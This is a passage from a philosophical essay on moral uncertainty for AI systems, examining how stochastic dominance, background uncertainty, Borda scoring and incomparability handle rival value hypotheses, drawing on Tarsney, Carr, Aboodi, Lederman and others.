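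Shared content supports dominance more than a structural rule can, because it also lets us compare levels. A world without beauty is exactly as good on one of Clara's theories as on the other. The distance between the two backgrounds is therefore the value of the beauty that already exists, which an AI could at least investigate. If its uncertainty about pleasure has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000, and it knows how much beauty there is, Act dominates as long as that beauty is worth less than about 1,100 hedons. If the total value of beauty is instead uncertain, with a Laplace distribution centred on zero, Act dominates as long as the scale of that distribution is below about 800. The main reason Act dominates in these cases is the uncertainty about pleasure, which is common to both theories.

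Tarsney doesn't think two theories can be compared this way just because both mention pleasure. Clara might believe that pleasure is the only value if moral realism is true, but that beauty also counts if morality is just whatever people happen to care about. A hedon might then matter more on the first theory than on the second. In another of his examples, Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a view that gives the badly off twice the weight of everyone else. Her second theory might count the badly off for more than utilitarianism does, or everyone else for less. The reasoning behind the theory may settle which. If not, Tarsney suggests that the ratio *r* between the weights the two theories give the badly off should lie between 1 and 2.

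A range like that is often enough to compare options by expected value. If *k* in the running example could be anything from 1 to 2, Act would have the higher expected value for every *k* in that range. But with Laplace backgrounds of equal width, each measured in its own units, Act would dominate only at *k* = 1.

A reader commenting on Armstrong's post suggested a crude version of the shared-content approach, in which a dollar has the same value on every theory, but then found a flaw. Suppose the value of spending money on a theory's goals grows with the logarithm of the amount. The less you spend, the more an extra dollar would achieve, so the rule scales the theory down and you spend even less, until you spend nothing on it.

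### Carr, Aboodi and the fish

Jennifer Carr argued in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) that the comparison problem goes away if agents divide their credence between hypotheses about how valuable their options are, rather than between theories. The hypotheses are all expressed in one unit, so agents can maximise expected value as usual. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that an agent with such hypotheses has nothing left to compare, but questions how anyone could justifiably arrive at them.

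He imagines Extani, who doesn't know whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the views of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Extani finds a blog post in which Singer sets out his view as a function to maximise, and an old manuscript in which Ross endorses another. Extani now has two functions and no theories, just as Carr advises, but there is still no reason to think that a 1 in Singer's function means the same as a 1 in Ross's.

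Inti is also unsure about eating fish, but her doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems to her negligible next to human concerns, but it also seems to her that this might be mere prejudice. She first assumes that the first intuition is right and sets the value of eating the fish at 1 and of a neutral act at 0. Avoiding the fish is then −1, because she would be left with her craving. Next she drops the intuition but keeps the unit. Avoiding the fish is still −1 because the frustration is just as bad, but eating it is now −6.

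| | Animal suffering is negligible (credence ½) | Animal suffering counts fully (credence ½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should avoid the fish. On these numbers, that holds whenever her credence in the second hypothesis is above 2/7, or about 29%. Under a narrow normalisation rule, the threshold would be 50%.

Aboodi concludes that what matters is whether the agent built the hypotheses herself around one unit, not whether she calls them theories. This seems right, but Inti's shared unit doesn't guarantee dominance, because her two backgrounds have different centres, as in the earlier case of insect welfare. With Laplace backgrounds of equal width, avoiding the fish dominates only if the centres are less than about 0.9 scale parameters apart.

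### When an AI's hypotheses share content

Many AI systems are in Extani's position, including any that combines separately trained reward models.

An AI is more like Inti if its hypotheses are variations on a single model of what people want. Suppose it knows that its user wants a task done and dislikes side effects, but doesn't know whether a unit of side effects is as bad as a unit of the task is good, or three times as bad. Act completes 5 units of the task and causes 2 units of side effects. If a unit of the task is worth 1 on both hypotheses, Act is worth 5 − 2 = 3 on the first and 5 − 6 = −1 on the second, which is the running example with *k* equal to 1.

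Even here, holding the task's value fixed needs a justification. The user's choices reveal only the ratio between the two weights, so the AI could equally well hold the badness of side effects fixed and let the task be worth a third as much on the second hypothesis, which would make *k* one third. Act has the higher expected value either way, but other decisions will depend on which weight is held fixed. The AI needs evidence about which of the two the user is unsure of, and it could get some by asking.

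Developers can also try to create shared content. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts the scores of several AI judges on a common scale using constants estimated from separate calibration data, so the scale doesn't shift with each new set of answers. It also says that converting scores to ranks doesn't justify adding them, and that developers must fit a judge's raw scores to a common target if those scores lack meaningful intervals. This works because all the judges are meant to measure the same quality. Rival value hypotheses differ on which quality to measure, so they can share a calibration target only if the value of something is already common to them all.

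## Hypotheses compared by rank only

Calculating expected value across hypotheses requires an exchange rate between them, which is hard to justify. Stochastic dominance uses only the order of payoffs, so it might still guide an AI whose hypotheses rank results without measuring the gaps between them. Tarsney proposes this using a case he calls Ordinal Risk, where numerals stand for ranks and a higher rank is better. The first option has a 0.3 chance of rank i and a 0.7 chance of rank ii. The second has a 0.7 chance of rank ii and a 0.3 chance of rank iii.

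| Chance of reaching at least rank | i | ii | iii |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second option | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Ranks can't be averaged, so neither option has an expected value, and a rule based on expected value permits both. But the second option dominates the first, and it seems obvious that the agent should take it. Tarsney counts this in favour of dominance, because the same rule covers both ordinal and cardinal hypotheses.

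### One ladder of ranks

The case works only if rank ii is the same rank whichever hypothesis is correct. A merely ordinal theory, as MacAskill (2014) describes it in *Normative Uncertainty*, ranks options only within its own list. If lying comes second on a utilitarian list and last on a Kantian one, it doesn't follow that lying is better if utilitarianism is correct than if Kantianism is. Tarsney uses his numerals to put the payoffs under every hypothesis in a single ranking, so he is assuming level comparability.

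Tarsney refers readers to a manuscript by Aboodi, *Working with ordinal intertheoretic choice-worthiness comparisons*. It is apparently unpublished, since it doesn't appear on Aboodi's list of publications, which includes forthcoming papers. As its title suggests, it also starts from ordinal comparisons between theories, which is the same as level comparability.

Even a complete common ladder may not settle whether one option dominates. If Act is better on A and Wait is better on B, there are six ways to merge the two rankings into one ladder. In four of them, one option has both the best and the worst of the four payoffs, so neither option dominates. In the other two, both payoffs on one hypothesis lie between the two payoffs on the other. The option favoured by the hypothesis with the outer payoffs then dominates, provided the AI's credence in that hypothesis is at least one half.

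Absolutist hypotheses, which forbid or require some acts whatever the consequences, seem well suited to the outer position. If keeping a duty outranks every ordinary good and breaking one is worse than every ordinary harm, ordinary payoffs always fall between the two.

### The promise and the Big Game

Tarsney works through such a case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. You have tickets to the Big Game this afternoon, but you may have promised your friend Petunia to help paint her house. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In another, you agreed by text message while in hospital on a narcotic painkiller, and you don't know whether a promise made in that state is binding. The second doubt is purely moral, since no further fact about the painkiller or the message would resolve it.

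Tarsney uses a model by Colyvan, Cox and Steele to represent the beliefs of someone who is certain that binding promises outweigh every non-moral reason. In this model, fulfilling an absolute duty has infinite positive value and violating one has infinite negative value.

| | Promise binding | No binding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

If the probability of a binding promise is exactly one half, painting dominates. Both options have an even chance of reaching 20, and painting has a better chance of reaching 5 and of reaching +∞. If the probability drops to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of reaching 20 and painting only 0.49, so dominance fails. Absolutists had long been accused of choosing their thresholds for acceptable moral risk arbitrarily, and this result gives them an argument for a threshold of one half. One school of Catholic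 moral theology, the probabiliorists, had already taught that a morally risky act is permissible only if it is more likely than not to be innocent.

Tarsney gets the same threshold with values of 9,001 and −9,001 in place of the infinities, and he notes that an ordinal scale would also work, because only the order of the values matters. With infinite values, even a tiny chance of breaking a promise makes an option's expected value infinitely bad, as bad as breaking it for certain. Dominance avoids this problem.

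The threshold falls if you might not enjoy the game. Suppose your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose is worth −10. The game now reaches 20 only if there was no promise and the team wins. If the probability of a binding promise is *q*, painting dominates when *q* is at least ⅔ · (1 − *q*), which means *q* must be at least 0.4.

All of this depends on two claims about levels. The first is that a broken promise is worse than a dull afternoon of painting that you didn't owe anyone, which is plausible for an absolutist. The second is that a kept promise is better than a free afternoon at the game. Many absolutists would deny the second claim, because they think keeping a promise merely avoids a wrong. If painting is worth 5 whether or not you promised, the game has both the best and the worst payoff, so painting cannot dominate unless you are certain that you promised.

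Tarsney's agent can judge such claims from a single moral outlook, because the agent doubts only one principle within it. An AI divided between an absolutist hypothesis and a utilitarian one would have to decide, without a shared outlook, whether keeping a promise under the first is better than curing a thousand people under the second.

Another objection is that the threshold ignores severity. It is one half both for a white lie and for punishing an innocent person, but surely a judge shouldn't convict when the chance of innocence is 0.49. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum, to which a deontologist can add stricter rules for graver wrongs. He concedes that this leaves a difficulty, because a threshold that depends on the gravity of the wrong pushes the view back towards expected value.

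### Adding up permitted risks

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different objection to thresholds. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a deliberate murderer to save his victims, but you must never kill someone who is endangering them innocently. Each skier has an independent 0.4 chance of being innocent, so the chance that a single shot kills an innocent person is below the threshold of one half. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It seems that shooting each skier is permissible, but shooting both is not.

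Tarsney answers with a principle he calls Minimalism, which says that dominance applies to single choices and that the status of a combination of choices depends only on the status of its parts. He thinks deontologists should find this natural because they already don't add up wrongs across choices. They hold, for example, that you may not tell a lie now even to save yourself from telling five equally bad lies later. On this view, shooting both skiers is permitted because each shot is, and the pair is not tested separately for dominance.

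Jackson and Smith have a harder version in which you could kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says you still face two choices, because you control separately whether each skier dies, even if one movement of a finger carries out both decisions. But if your only available shot would kill both, you face one choice with a 0.64 risk, and taking the shot is forbidden. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could have shot them separately. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

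Tarsney argues that an absolutist must accept something like it anyway. Most people would let someone run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do it, and it is hard to see why one person should be forbidden to do it a thousand times over a lifetime, although an innocent person will then almost certainly die (probability about 0.99996). From there he moves by small steps to a single act that is certain to kill ten innocent people and save ten thousand. An absolutist has to refuse one of the steps. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop is between making a thousand choices with one movement and making one choice with the same effects, which is where Minimalism draws the line.

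In a 2008 paper, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch offer another reply. If the ban on killing rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, each skier's complaint depends on the probability that he himself is innocent, and it is no stronger because someone else is also at risk. The number of bullets is then irrelevant, which is an advantage over Tarsney's reply, but only absolutists who ground their constraints in individual complaints can use this argument.

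### The threshold collapses

None of these cases includes uncertainty about the rest of the world. In a footnote, Tarsney says that such uncertainty can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero, but he gives no figures and doesn't argue that a deontologist should be uncertain in this way. The figures below are new calculations from his payoffs.

Add a Laplace background with a scale of 1,000 to the finite payoffs, and let *q* again be the probability of a binding promise. At any finite level *x*, painting has the advantage if the promise was binding, because painting then reaches *x* and the game doesn't. The game has the advantage only if there was no promise *and* the background falls short of *x* by between 5 and 20, so that 20 is enough to get there and 5 isn't. That window is 15 units wide. Even when it sits right across the peak, it holds only about 0.75% of the probability. If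 *c* is the difference between the two finite payoffs and *s* is the scale of the background, painting dominates when

*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ 1 − *e*^(−*c*/2*s*).

With *c* at 15 and *s* at 1,000, the threshold is about 0.0074. Without the background it was 0.5.

The background makes an even bigger difference if keeping the promise earns nothing special, so that painting is worth 5 either way. Dominance was impossible without the background because only the game could reach high levels. Once the background is added, painting can reach them too, and the game's extra 15 units raise the chance of reaching any given high level by at most about 1.5 percentage points. A probability of 0.015 that going to the game breaks a promise is enough to cancel that increase.

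| Scale of the background | Threshold if keeping is +∞ and breaking is −∞ | Threshold if only breaking is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| no background | 0.5 | dominance impossible |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000075 | 0.000015 |

Using 9,001 instead of infinity makes almost no difference to the 0.0074, because the gap between a kept and a broken promise is far larger than the width of the background.

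Suppose an AI is almost sure of utilitarianism but gives a little credence to an absolute ban on killing, and it can save ten people by killing one. On the utilitarian hypothesis, killing is better by nine lives. Suppose also that respecting the ban ranks above everything on the utilitarian scale and violating it ranks below everything. With a background scale of 1,000 lives, refusing to kill dominates once the credence in the ban exceeds about 0.45%, so an AI that is 99.5% sure of utilitarianism would have to let the ten die. The AI knows only how the ban ranks against utilitarian outcomes, and has no exchange rate between the hypotheses or measure of how bad killing is.

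The Necessity Theorem's limit on long shots still applies, so for any given background there is a credence below which the ban no longer determines the choice. This improves on expected value, under which an infinitely weighty ban determines the choice however small the credence in it. But the limit gives little protection to an agent as uncertain about the universe as Tarsney thinks we should be. His first step involves a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Even if refraining has no special value, it dominates taking the risk at a background scale of 1,000 lives, where the threshold is just under 1%. With an interquartile range of a billion lives, Tarsney's cautious figure, any risk above about one in 70 million is forbidden. Tarsney calls the refusal to allow such risks "utterly paralyzing".

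According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tiny probability of violating an extremely weighty constraint is one of the considerations that threaten to take over moral decisions. It describes this as a problem for consequentialists, non-consequentialists and the morally uncertain. Stochastic dominance seemed to solve the problem only when background uncertainty was ignored.

An absolutist could refuse to count the background. On the minimalist view, deontological assessment concerns the choice at hand, and someone who judges a choice in isolation has no obvious reason to include distant galaxies in its payoff. But in these examples the background is added to the *finite* payoffs, such as the pleasure of the game or the lives saved. To exclude it, the absolutist would have to stop caring about total welfare, or about how well their own life goes, even where no duty is at stake,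 which an AI that is nearly certain of utilitarianism can't do.

The other way to avoid the collapse is to reject the ladder. The ban controls the choice only because somebody placed it outside the range of utilitarian payoffs. If the AI holds that a violation under the absolutist hypothesis is about as bad as a hundred deaths under the utilitarian one, the result changes completely, but the AI is also using much more information.

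### How rankings can yield a unit

The widths of the backgrounds in these calculations need units, and Tarsney acknowledges that his argument from background uncertainty needs payoffs that one can measure and add. An ordinal hypothesis can supply such payoffs if its ordering is rich enough to produce a unit by itself.

The ordering has to cover simple and background payoffs together. If a hypothesis ranks complete situations, each consisting of what the AI brings about and the state of the rest of the world, we can measure the effect of curing one patient against changes in the rest of the world.

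Suppose the world is in some state *b*₀ and the patient is cured. Let *b*₁ be a better state of the world such that *b*₁ without the cure is exactly as good as *b*₀ with it. Let *b*₂ be a state such that *b*₂ without the cure is exactly as good as *b*₁ with it, and so on. The steps from *b*₀ to *b*₁ and from *b*₁ to *b*₂ are equally large, since each makes up for the same missing cure, so they form a ruler with one cure as its unit. If preventing a flood with the world at *b*₀ is exactly as good as *b*₃ without preventing it, preventing the flood is worth three cures. This method requires only a ranking of outcomes, with no judgments about how much better one is than another.

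In measurement theory this is called an additive conjoint structure. It requires that the background never affect the ranking of simple payoffs, and that there be enough possible backgrounds to match each change in the simple payoff. Tarsney's two theorems apply to the resulting numbers.

So a hypothesis that looks ordinal may contain a unit that nobody has extracted. But a list of options from best to worst isn't enough to extract it, since the list contains no trade-offs against the background. Absolutist hypotheses fail in a different way. An absolutist about promises holds that no improvement in the rest of the world makes up for a broken promise, so there is no *b*₁, and the promise can't be measured against the background however carefully one questions the absolutist.

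The procedure also produces a separate scale for each hypothesis. Measuring value in cures on both A and B does not show that a cure matters equally on both. A common ranking of levels across the hypotheses would help, because it would give every level on A's scale a place on B's, but the spacing may still differ. Suppose levels 0, 10 and 20 on A rank equal to levels 0, 20 and 25 on B. One unit on A is then worth two units on B between A's levels 0 and 10, but only half a unit between 10 and 20. Because there is no single conversion rate, expected value still cannot be calculated across the hypotheses. Stochastic dominance can be applied because it needs only the ranking.

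### Matching payoffs by percentile

One mechanical way to build the ladder uses the AI's own uncertainty about how much the world is worth. For each hypothesis, the AI finds the percentile at which a payoff falls in this background distribution, and it treats payoffs at the same percentile as equally good. A payoff better than 70% of the background on A would then rank equal to one better than 70% of the background on B.

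Percentiles depend only on order, so any rescaling of a hypothesis leaves them unchanged. Neither the exchange rate nor the distance between the backgrounds' centres affects them.

For Act and Wait the condition for dominance becomes very simple. Let *p* be the credence in A, and let Act gain *a* on A and lose *b* on B, each in its own hypothesis's units. Near the *u*-th fraction of a Laplace distribution, a small gain of *a* moves a payoff up by about *a*/(scale) times *u* or 1 − *u*, whichever is smaller. The same factor applies on both hypotheses and cancels, so for small stakes Act dominates when

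*p* · *a*/(scale of A's background) ≥ (1 − *p*) · *b*/(scale of B's background),

with Act strictly ahead if the left side is larger. (For larger stakes, replace *a*/scale with 1 − *e*^(−*a*/scale) and *b*/scale with *e*^(*b*/scale) − 1.) In the running example the two sides are 0.0015 and 0.0005, so Act dominates. With an assumed exchange rate, the same comparison showed only which option *could* dominate. Percentile matching makes that option actually dominate, and the discovery of a buried city no longer interferes.

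This gives the same result as normalising the centres and widths of the two backgrounds, as long as the backgrounds have the same shape. If their shapes differ, the two methods give different results, which is awkward. Suppose both backgrounds have the same centre and interquartile range.

| Background on A | Background on B | Levels matched by value, *k* = 1 | Levels matched by percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
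| Laplace | Laplace | Act dominates | Act dominates |
| Laplace | Cauchy | neither option | Act dominates |
| Cauchy | Laplace | Act dominates | neither option |

As before, a heavy-tailed background on A helps Act when we match by value, but it hurts Act when we match by percentile. The extreme percentiles of a Cauchy distribution are so far apart that a gain of 3 hardly moves a payoff from one to the next. In the last row, Act falls behind in roughly the top and bottom 7.5% of percentiles. So whether the AI is free to wait can depend on which of two reasonable-looking methods we use to build the ladder.

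Percentile matching is hard to justify in a way that would settle this. The method shares two drawbacks with normalising over the backgrounds. It makes the middling world equally good on both hypotheses, and it gives more weight to any hypothesis on which the AI is well informed.

One might defend comparing results by percentile as fair, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend giving hypotheses equal say. But then it loses the argument that made dominance convincing. Methuselah's gamble gave him a better chance of however many happy years he wanted. With percentiles, Act instead gives a better chance of a result that is high relative to what the AI expected on whichever hypothesis is correct. Somebody who wants the world to go well has no particular reason to want that. Measured by percentile, a small improvement on a hypothesis where the AI expected little variation might count for more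 than a large one where it expected a great deal.

### Borda scoring

Another approach borrows from voting and does not compare levels of value across hypotheses. In the chapter *Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy* of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues discuss ordinal theories with neither comparable units nor comparable levels. They reject both following the theory you find most likely and choosing the option most likely to be best. They defend the Borda rule for cases where expected value is unavailable. In its simplest form, an option gets one point under a hypothesis for every option that the hypothesis ranks below it. The AI weights these points by its credence in each hypothesis and picks the option with the highest total.

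With only two options, the Borda rule favors the one that is better according to the hypotheses holding most of the credence. In the promise case, painting ranks higher if the promise is more likely than not to be binding. This threshold is nearly the same as Tarsney's but has a different basis. The Borda rule doesn't require a claim about whether a kept promise is better than a free afternoon, and background uncertainty doesn't move the threshold, because the rule doesn't use overall payoffs. Under this rule, the AI with 0.5% credence in a ban on killing would save the ten.

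Adding a third option shows the drawback. Act and Wait tie when the AI is evenly divided between A and B. Suppose there is also Stall, which is like Wait but wastes some time, so it is worse than Wait on both hypotheses but still better than Act on B.

| | Points on A | Points on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stall | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Wait now wins, although nobody would choose Stall. If we instead add a wasteful variant of Act that is better than Wait on A, Act wins. The narrow normalisation rules could be manipulated in the same way, because they too measure importance using whichever options are available. Dominance can't be manipulated this way, because whether Act dominates Wait depends only on those two options.

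### Is anything merely ordinal?

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr objects that a voting rule using only rankings treats every theory as merely ordinal, and so discards information that is important in cardinal theories. She thinks the Borda rule makes the opposite mistake with ordinal theories. It scores their options 1, 2, 3 and so on, which implies equal gaps between the options that nothing in the theories supports.

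Carr also suggests that it might never be rational to give any credence to a merely ordinal theory. Suppose there are three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving it $4,999, or bombing a school. A merely ordinal theory ranks them in that order, but it cannot represent the second as slightly worse than the first and the third as *far* worse than either. Carr calls this absurd.

The objection is at least as damaging to ordinal dominance. An agent might have to choose between giving $4,999 for certain and flipping a coin that leads either to giving $5,000 or to bombing the school. The coin flip has both the best and the worst possible results, so neither option dominates, and an agent who relied on ordinal dominance alone would be free to flip the coin. Adding background uncertainty helps when a hypothesis gives its payoffs sizes as well as ranks. In the promise case, the threshold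 without a background is one half whether the game is better than painting by 15 or by 150. With a background of scale 1,000, it is 0.0074 in the first case and 0.067 in the second, so a larger sacrifice now permits a greater risk. But a background can't determine the size of a wrong that a hypothesis only ranks, so a white lie still counts for as much as a murder if both are at the bottom of the ranking.

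Carr instead represents a theory that lacks exact magnitudes by a *set* of value functions, and accepts only what holds on all of them. The bombing might be far worse than the smaller donation on every function, though how many times worse varies between them. A merely ordinal theory is the extreme case, in which the functions have only the order in common. One candidate rule permits any option that has the highest expected value on at least one function in the set. Carr concedes that for merely ordinal theories, rules of this kind would exclude hardly anything beyond options that are no better on any theory and worse on some.

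The comparison problem returns for theories in between. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two theories, each represented by two functions. To calculate an expected value, she has to pair a function from one theory with a function from the other. In Carr's example, one way of pairing them gives option A expected values of 4.5 and 0 and option B values of 1 and 2, so either option may be chosen. The other way gives A values of 2.5 and 2 and B 1.5 both times, so only A is permitted. Neither theory determines which functions belong together, even when all of them share a unit. Allowing every pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it loses comparisons that do hold. If two theories value self-realisation in exactly the same imprecise way and one of them also values happiness, then a life with both is better on that theory than on the other, however one makes the shared part precise, but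 some of the permitted pairings imply otherwise.

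## Hypotheses that cannot be compared at all

Suppose the AI cannot say whether a payoff under hypothesis A is better or worse than a payoff under hypothesis B. Each hypothesis still ranks its own payoffs, but together the payoffs form only a partial ordering, in which some pairs have no ranking. The usual definition of stochastic dominance gives wrong results for such orderings.

### Repairing the definition

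In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell illustrates the problem using a choice between two cafés. Inga wants good coffee and a calm atmosphere, and neither is better than the other. The Percolator offers both when it is open, but a third of the time it is closed and she loses most of her writing day. Quixote's is equally likely to offer both, only good coffee, or only a calm atmosphere.

| Chance of a result at least as good as | neither | coffee only | atmosphere only | both |
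|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolator | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Quixote's | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The Percolator dominates by the usual definition. But if a lost day is much worse than bad coffee or a crowd, Inga should go to Quixote's. The table leaves out the chance of getting *at least one* of the two things she wants, which is 2/3 at the Percolator and 1 at Quixote's.

Russell repairs this by testing sets of results instead of single results. A set is closed under improvement if, whenever it contains a result, it also contains everything at least as good. One option dominates another if, for each such set, it is at least as likely to land in the set, and for at least one set it is more likely to. Russell proves that, for options with countably many possible results, the first option passes the weak form of this test (at least as likely for each set) exactly when the two options' possible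 results can be paired up, probability for probability, so that the first option's result is at least as good in every pair.

When A and B are wholly incomparable, a closed set consists of everything above some threshold on A together with everything above some threshold on B. The two thresholds are independent, and either part can be empty. If the B part is empty, the test compares the options' chances of reaching the threshold on A. The AI's choice doesn't affect which hypothesis is correct, so its credence in A multiplies both sides and cancels. The same goes for B when the A part is empty. An option that passes every A-only test and every B-only test also passes the mixed ones, since its chance of landing in a mixed set is the sum of its chances of landing in each part.

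So the test reduces to within-hypothesis dominance, in which one option stochastically dominates the other on each hypothesis taken separately, though an exact tie on one hypothesis is allowed. This is safe because every pair in the matching condition lies within a single hypothesis. Unlike in the coin-ticket argument, no payoff has to move from one hypothesis to another.

### What carries over

The result that Tarsney and Pomatto et al. found on one scale applies to each hypothesis separately. If an option has the higher expected value on both A and B, enough background uncertainty on each makes it stochastically dominant on each, and therefore dominant overall.

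Suppose the Basic Gamble wins 2 or loses 1 at even odds on A, and the same act wins 5 or loses 4 on B, which values ancient forests. The background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10 on A and 100 on B, each in its own units. The gamble dominates on A, as it did when all value was measured on one scale. On B it raises the chance of reaching at least the centre of the background from 50% to 50.2%, and it also raises the chance of reaching every other level. The same would be true on B for any background scale above about 20.1.

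Each test takes one hypothesis as given, so it needs no exchange rate between hypotheses. It doesn't matter how far apart the two backgrounds are centred or whether one has heavier tails, so the discovery of a buried city has no effect. It also doesn't matter that the correct hypothesis determines both the gamble's payoffs and the value of the rest of the world, because the background only has to be independent of the gamble's result within each hypothesis.

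In the running example, neither option dominates. Act gains 3 on A and loses 1 on B, so with Laplace backgrounds it is more likely to reach any given level of value on A and less likely to on B. More background uncertainty doesn't change this. Act doesn't dominate even if the AI is 99.9999% sure of A, because the credences cancel when the options are compared on each hypothesis separately.

Within-hypothesis dominance therefore prevents swamping by giving every hypothesis a veto. A hypothesis with enormous stakes and little credence can't make an option compulsory by itself, but it can prevent any option from being compulsory. If the AI gives even slight credence to both a hypothesis and its exact reverse, any option that dominates another under the first is dominated by it under the second. Dominance can then settle only choices between options that both hypotheses rank equally. To get any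 guidance from this test, the AI has to rule out some hypotheses entirely.

### Opaque sweetening

Even where the hypotheses seem to agree, some philosophers doubt that dominance should guide choices between incomparable results. The dispute began with a puzzle that Caspar Hare published in 2010. Suppose building a clinic is better according to A, protecting a forest is better according to B, and an extra dollar for whichever project goes ahead is an improvement according to both. The AI can choose between two ways of using a fair coin to select the project.

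| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | clinic | forest |
| Sweetened | forest + $1 | clinic + $1 |

Sweetened gives the same chance of each project as Plain, plus a dollar. But if the coin lands heads, the AI does not prefer the forest and a dollar to the clinic, and if it lands tails, it does not prefer the clinic and a dollar to the forest. The AI seems to know in advance that it won't prefer the outcome of Sweetened to the outcome of Plain, so it is unclear why it would be required to choose Sweetened.

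Hare cautiously preferred a view he called Prospectism, which recommends the option with the best probability distribution over results. Ryan Doody, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, notes the complaint that this view sometimes requires choosing an option that cannot turn out better than its alternative. He thinks critics have pressed the complaint too quickly, but argues that Prospectism has worse problems. Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), argues that we should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some of their outcomes are incomparable, which favours Sweetened.

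Francis and Gustafsson agree, and argue against the idea that you may always share the lack of preference you would have if fully informed. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. You know that if you were fully informed, you would prefer one of the two bets to not betting, but it may still be rational not to bet. So some facts about your informed preferences don't carry over to your present ones, and anyone who relies on the lack of an informed preference has to explain why it carries over.

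They also argue directly that it can't matter which side of the coin brings which result. Suppose a coin flip gives you an apple on one side and poison on the other. You prefer the apple, but you don't care whether it comes on heads or tails. The same is true of an orange and poison. They prove from two standard principles of rational preference that you must then also be indifferent about which side brings the apple and which the orange, even if you can't rank apples and oranges. Swapping the sides in the Plain option therefore makes it no better or worse, and Sweetened beats the swapped version by a dollar on each side.

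Within-hypothesis dominance gives the same answer, because on both A and B the Sweetened option offers an even chance of either project with a dollar added. The case for this answer is stronger here than in Hare's original puzzle, because Sweetened can turn out better. If the coin lands heads and B is correct, the forest and a dollar is better than the clinic, even though the AI doesn't know which hypothesis is correct.

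### Lederman's Hard Game

Harvey Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024) presents a conflict that doesn't depend on which side of a coin brings which prize. Mira likes both marbles and matchsticks but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She wouldn't prefer to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she isn't indifferent between either trade and keeping what she has. In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these trades she gets.

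On average the game brings her one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either prize to what she has. Lederman calls the principle behind this second consideration Negative Dominance: you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

It is tempting to reply that averages are a poor guide when goods are incomparable. Lederman shows that much less is needed to reach the same conclusion. Suppose only that Mira is neutral about risk when a single good is at stake, and that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble equally good. (The second assumption follows from the standard axiom of Independence.)

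1. A four-sided die brings her +4 matchsticks, −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles or −4 marbles. The gains and losses of each good cancel out, so she is indifferent between rolling the die and keeping what she has.

2. Now add four marbles to the result that costs her matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that costs her marbles. She must prefer this improved die to what she has.

3. Two of the four results now bring exactly four marbles, with either no change in matchsticks or a loss of four. Only matchsticks vary between them, so she can replace both with their average, four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two average out at four matchsticks for two marbles. The improved die is therefore as good as the Hard Game.

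So she should prefer the Hard Game, contrary to Negative Dominance. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives the formal proof and also shows that one can keep Negative Dominance by giving up Independence. A theory that does this can satisfy stochastic dominance and still rank gambles by their averages whenever all their prizes are comparable. Lederman doesn't endorse giving up either principle, but finds it very surprising that Mira should have to prefer a gamble for reasons other than how good its prizes are.

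Francis and Gustafsson disagree. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The certain package offers more money and more holiday than the gamble does on average, so someone who values both linearly should prefer it, even if they can't rank it against either of the other packages. On their view, people care about money and holiday, and Negative Dominance treats the overall ranking as if it mattered for its own sake.

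### From people to hypotheses

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use the same principle in an argument that nothing is incomparable, in *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change that. Two lotteries affect two people.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
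| Lottery 1 | one artist, one banker | the same with the roles reversed |
| Lottery 2 | two slightly better-off artists | two bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, and the artist's life is better in Lottery 2. Lottery 2 therefore gives both people better prospects. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that you must give up one of three things: Negative Dominance, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, or the incomparability of the two lives. They mostly present this as a reason to give up incomparability, but think that defenders of incomparability would do best to reject Negative Dominance.

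An AI faces the Hard Game whenever chance determines which of its hypotheses will show a gain. Suppose a coin flip yields either +4 on hypothesis A and −2 on hypothesis B, or −2 on A and +4 on B. On each hypothesis this is the Basic Gamble with doubled stakes, so with a Laplace background of scale 4.2 or more on each, playing stochastically dominates refusing. But neither outcome is better than the status quo on both hypotheses.

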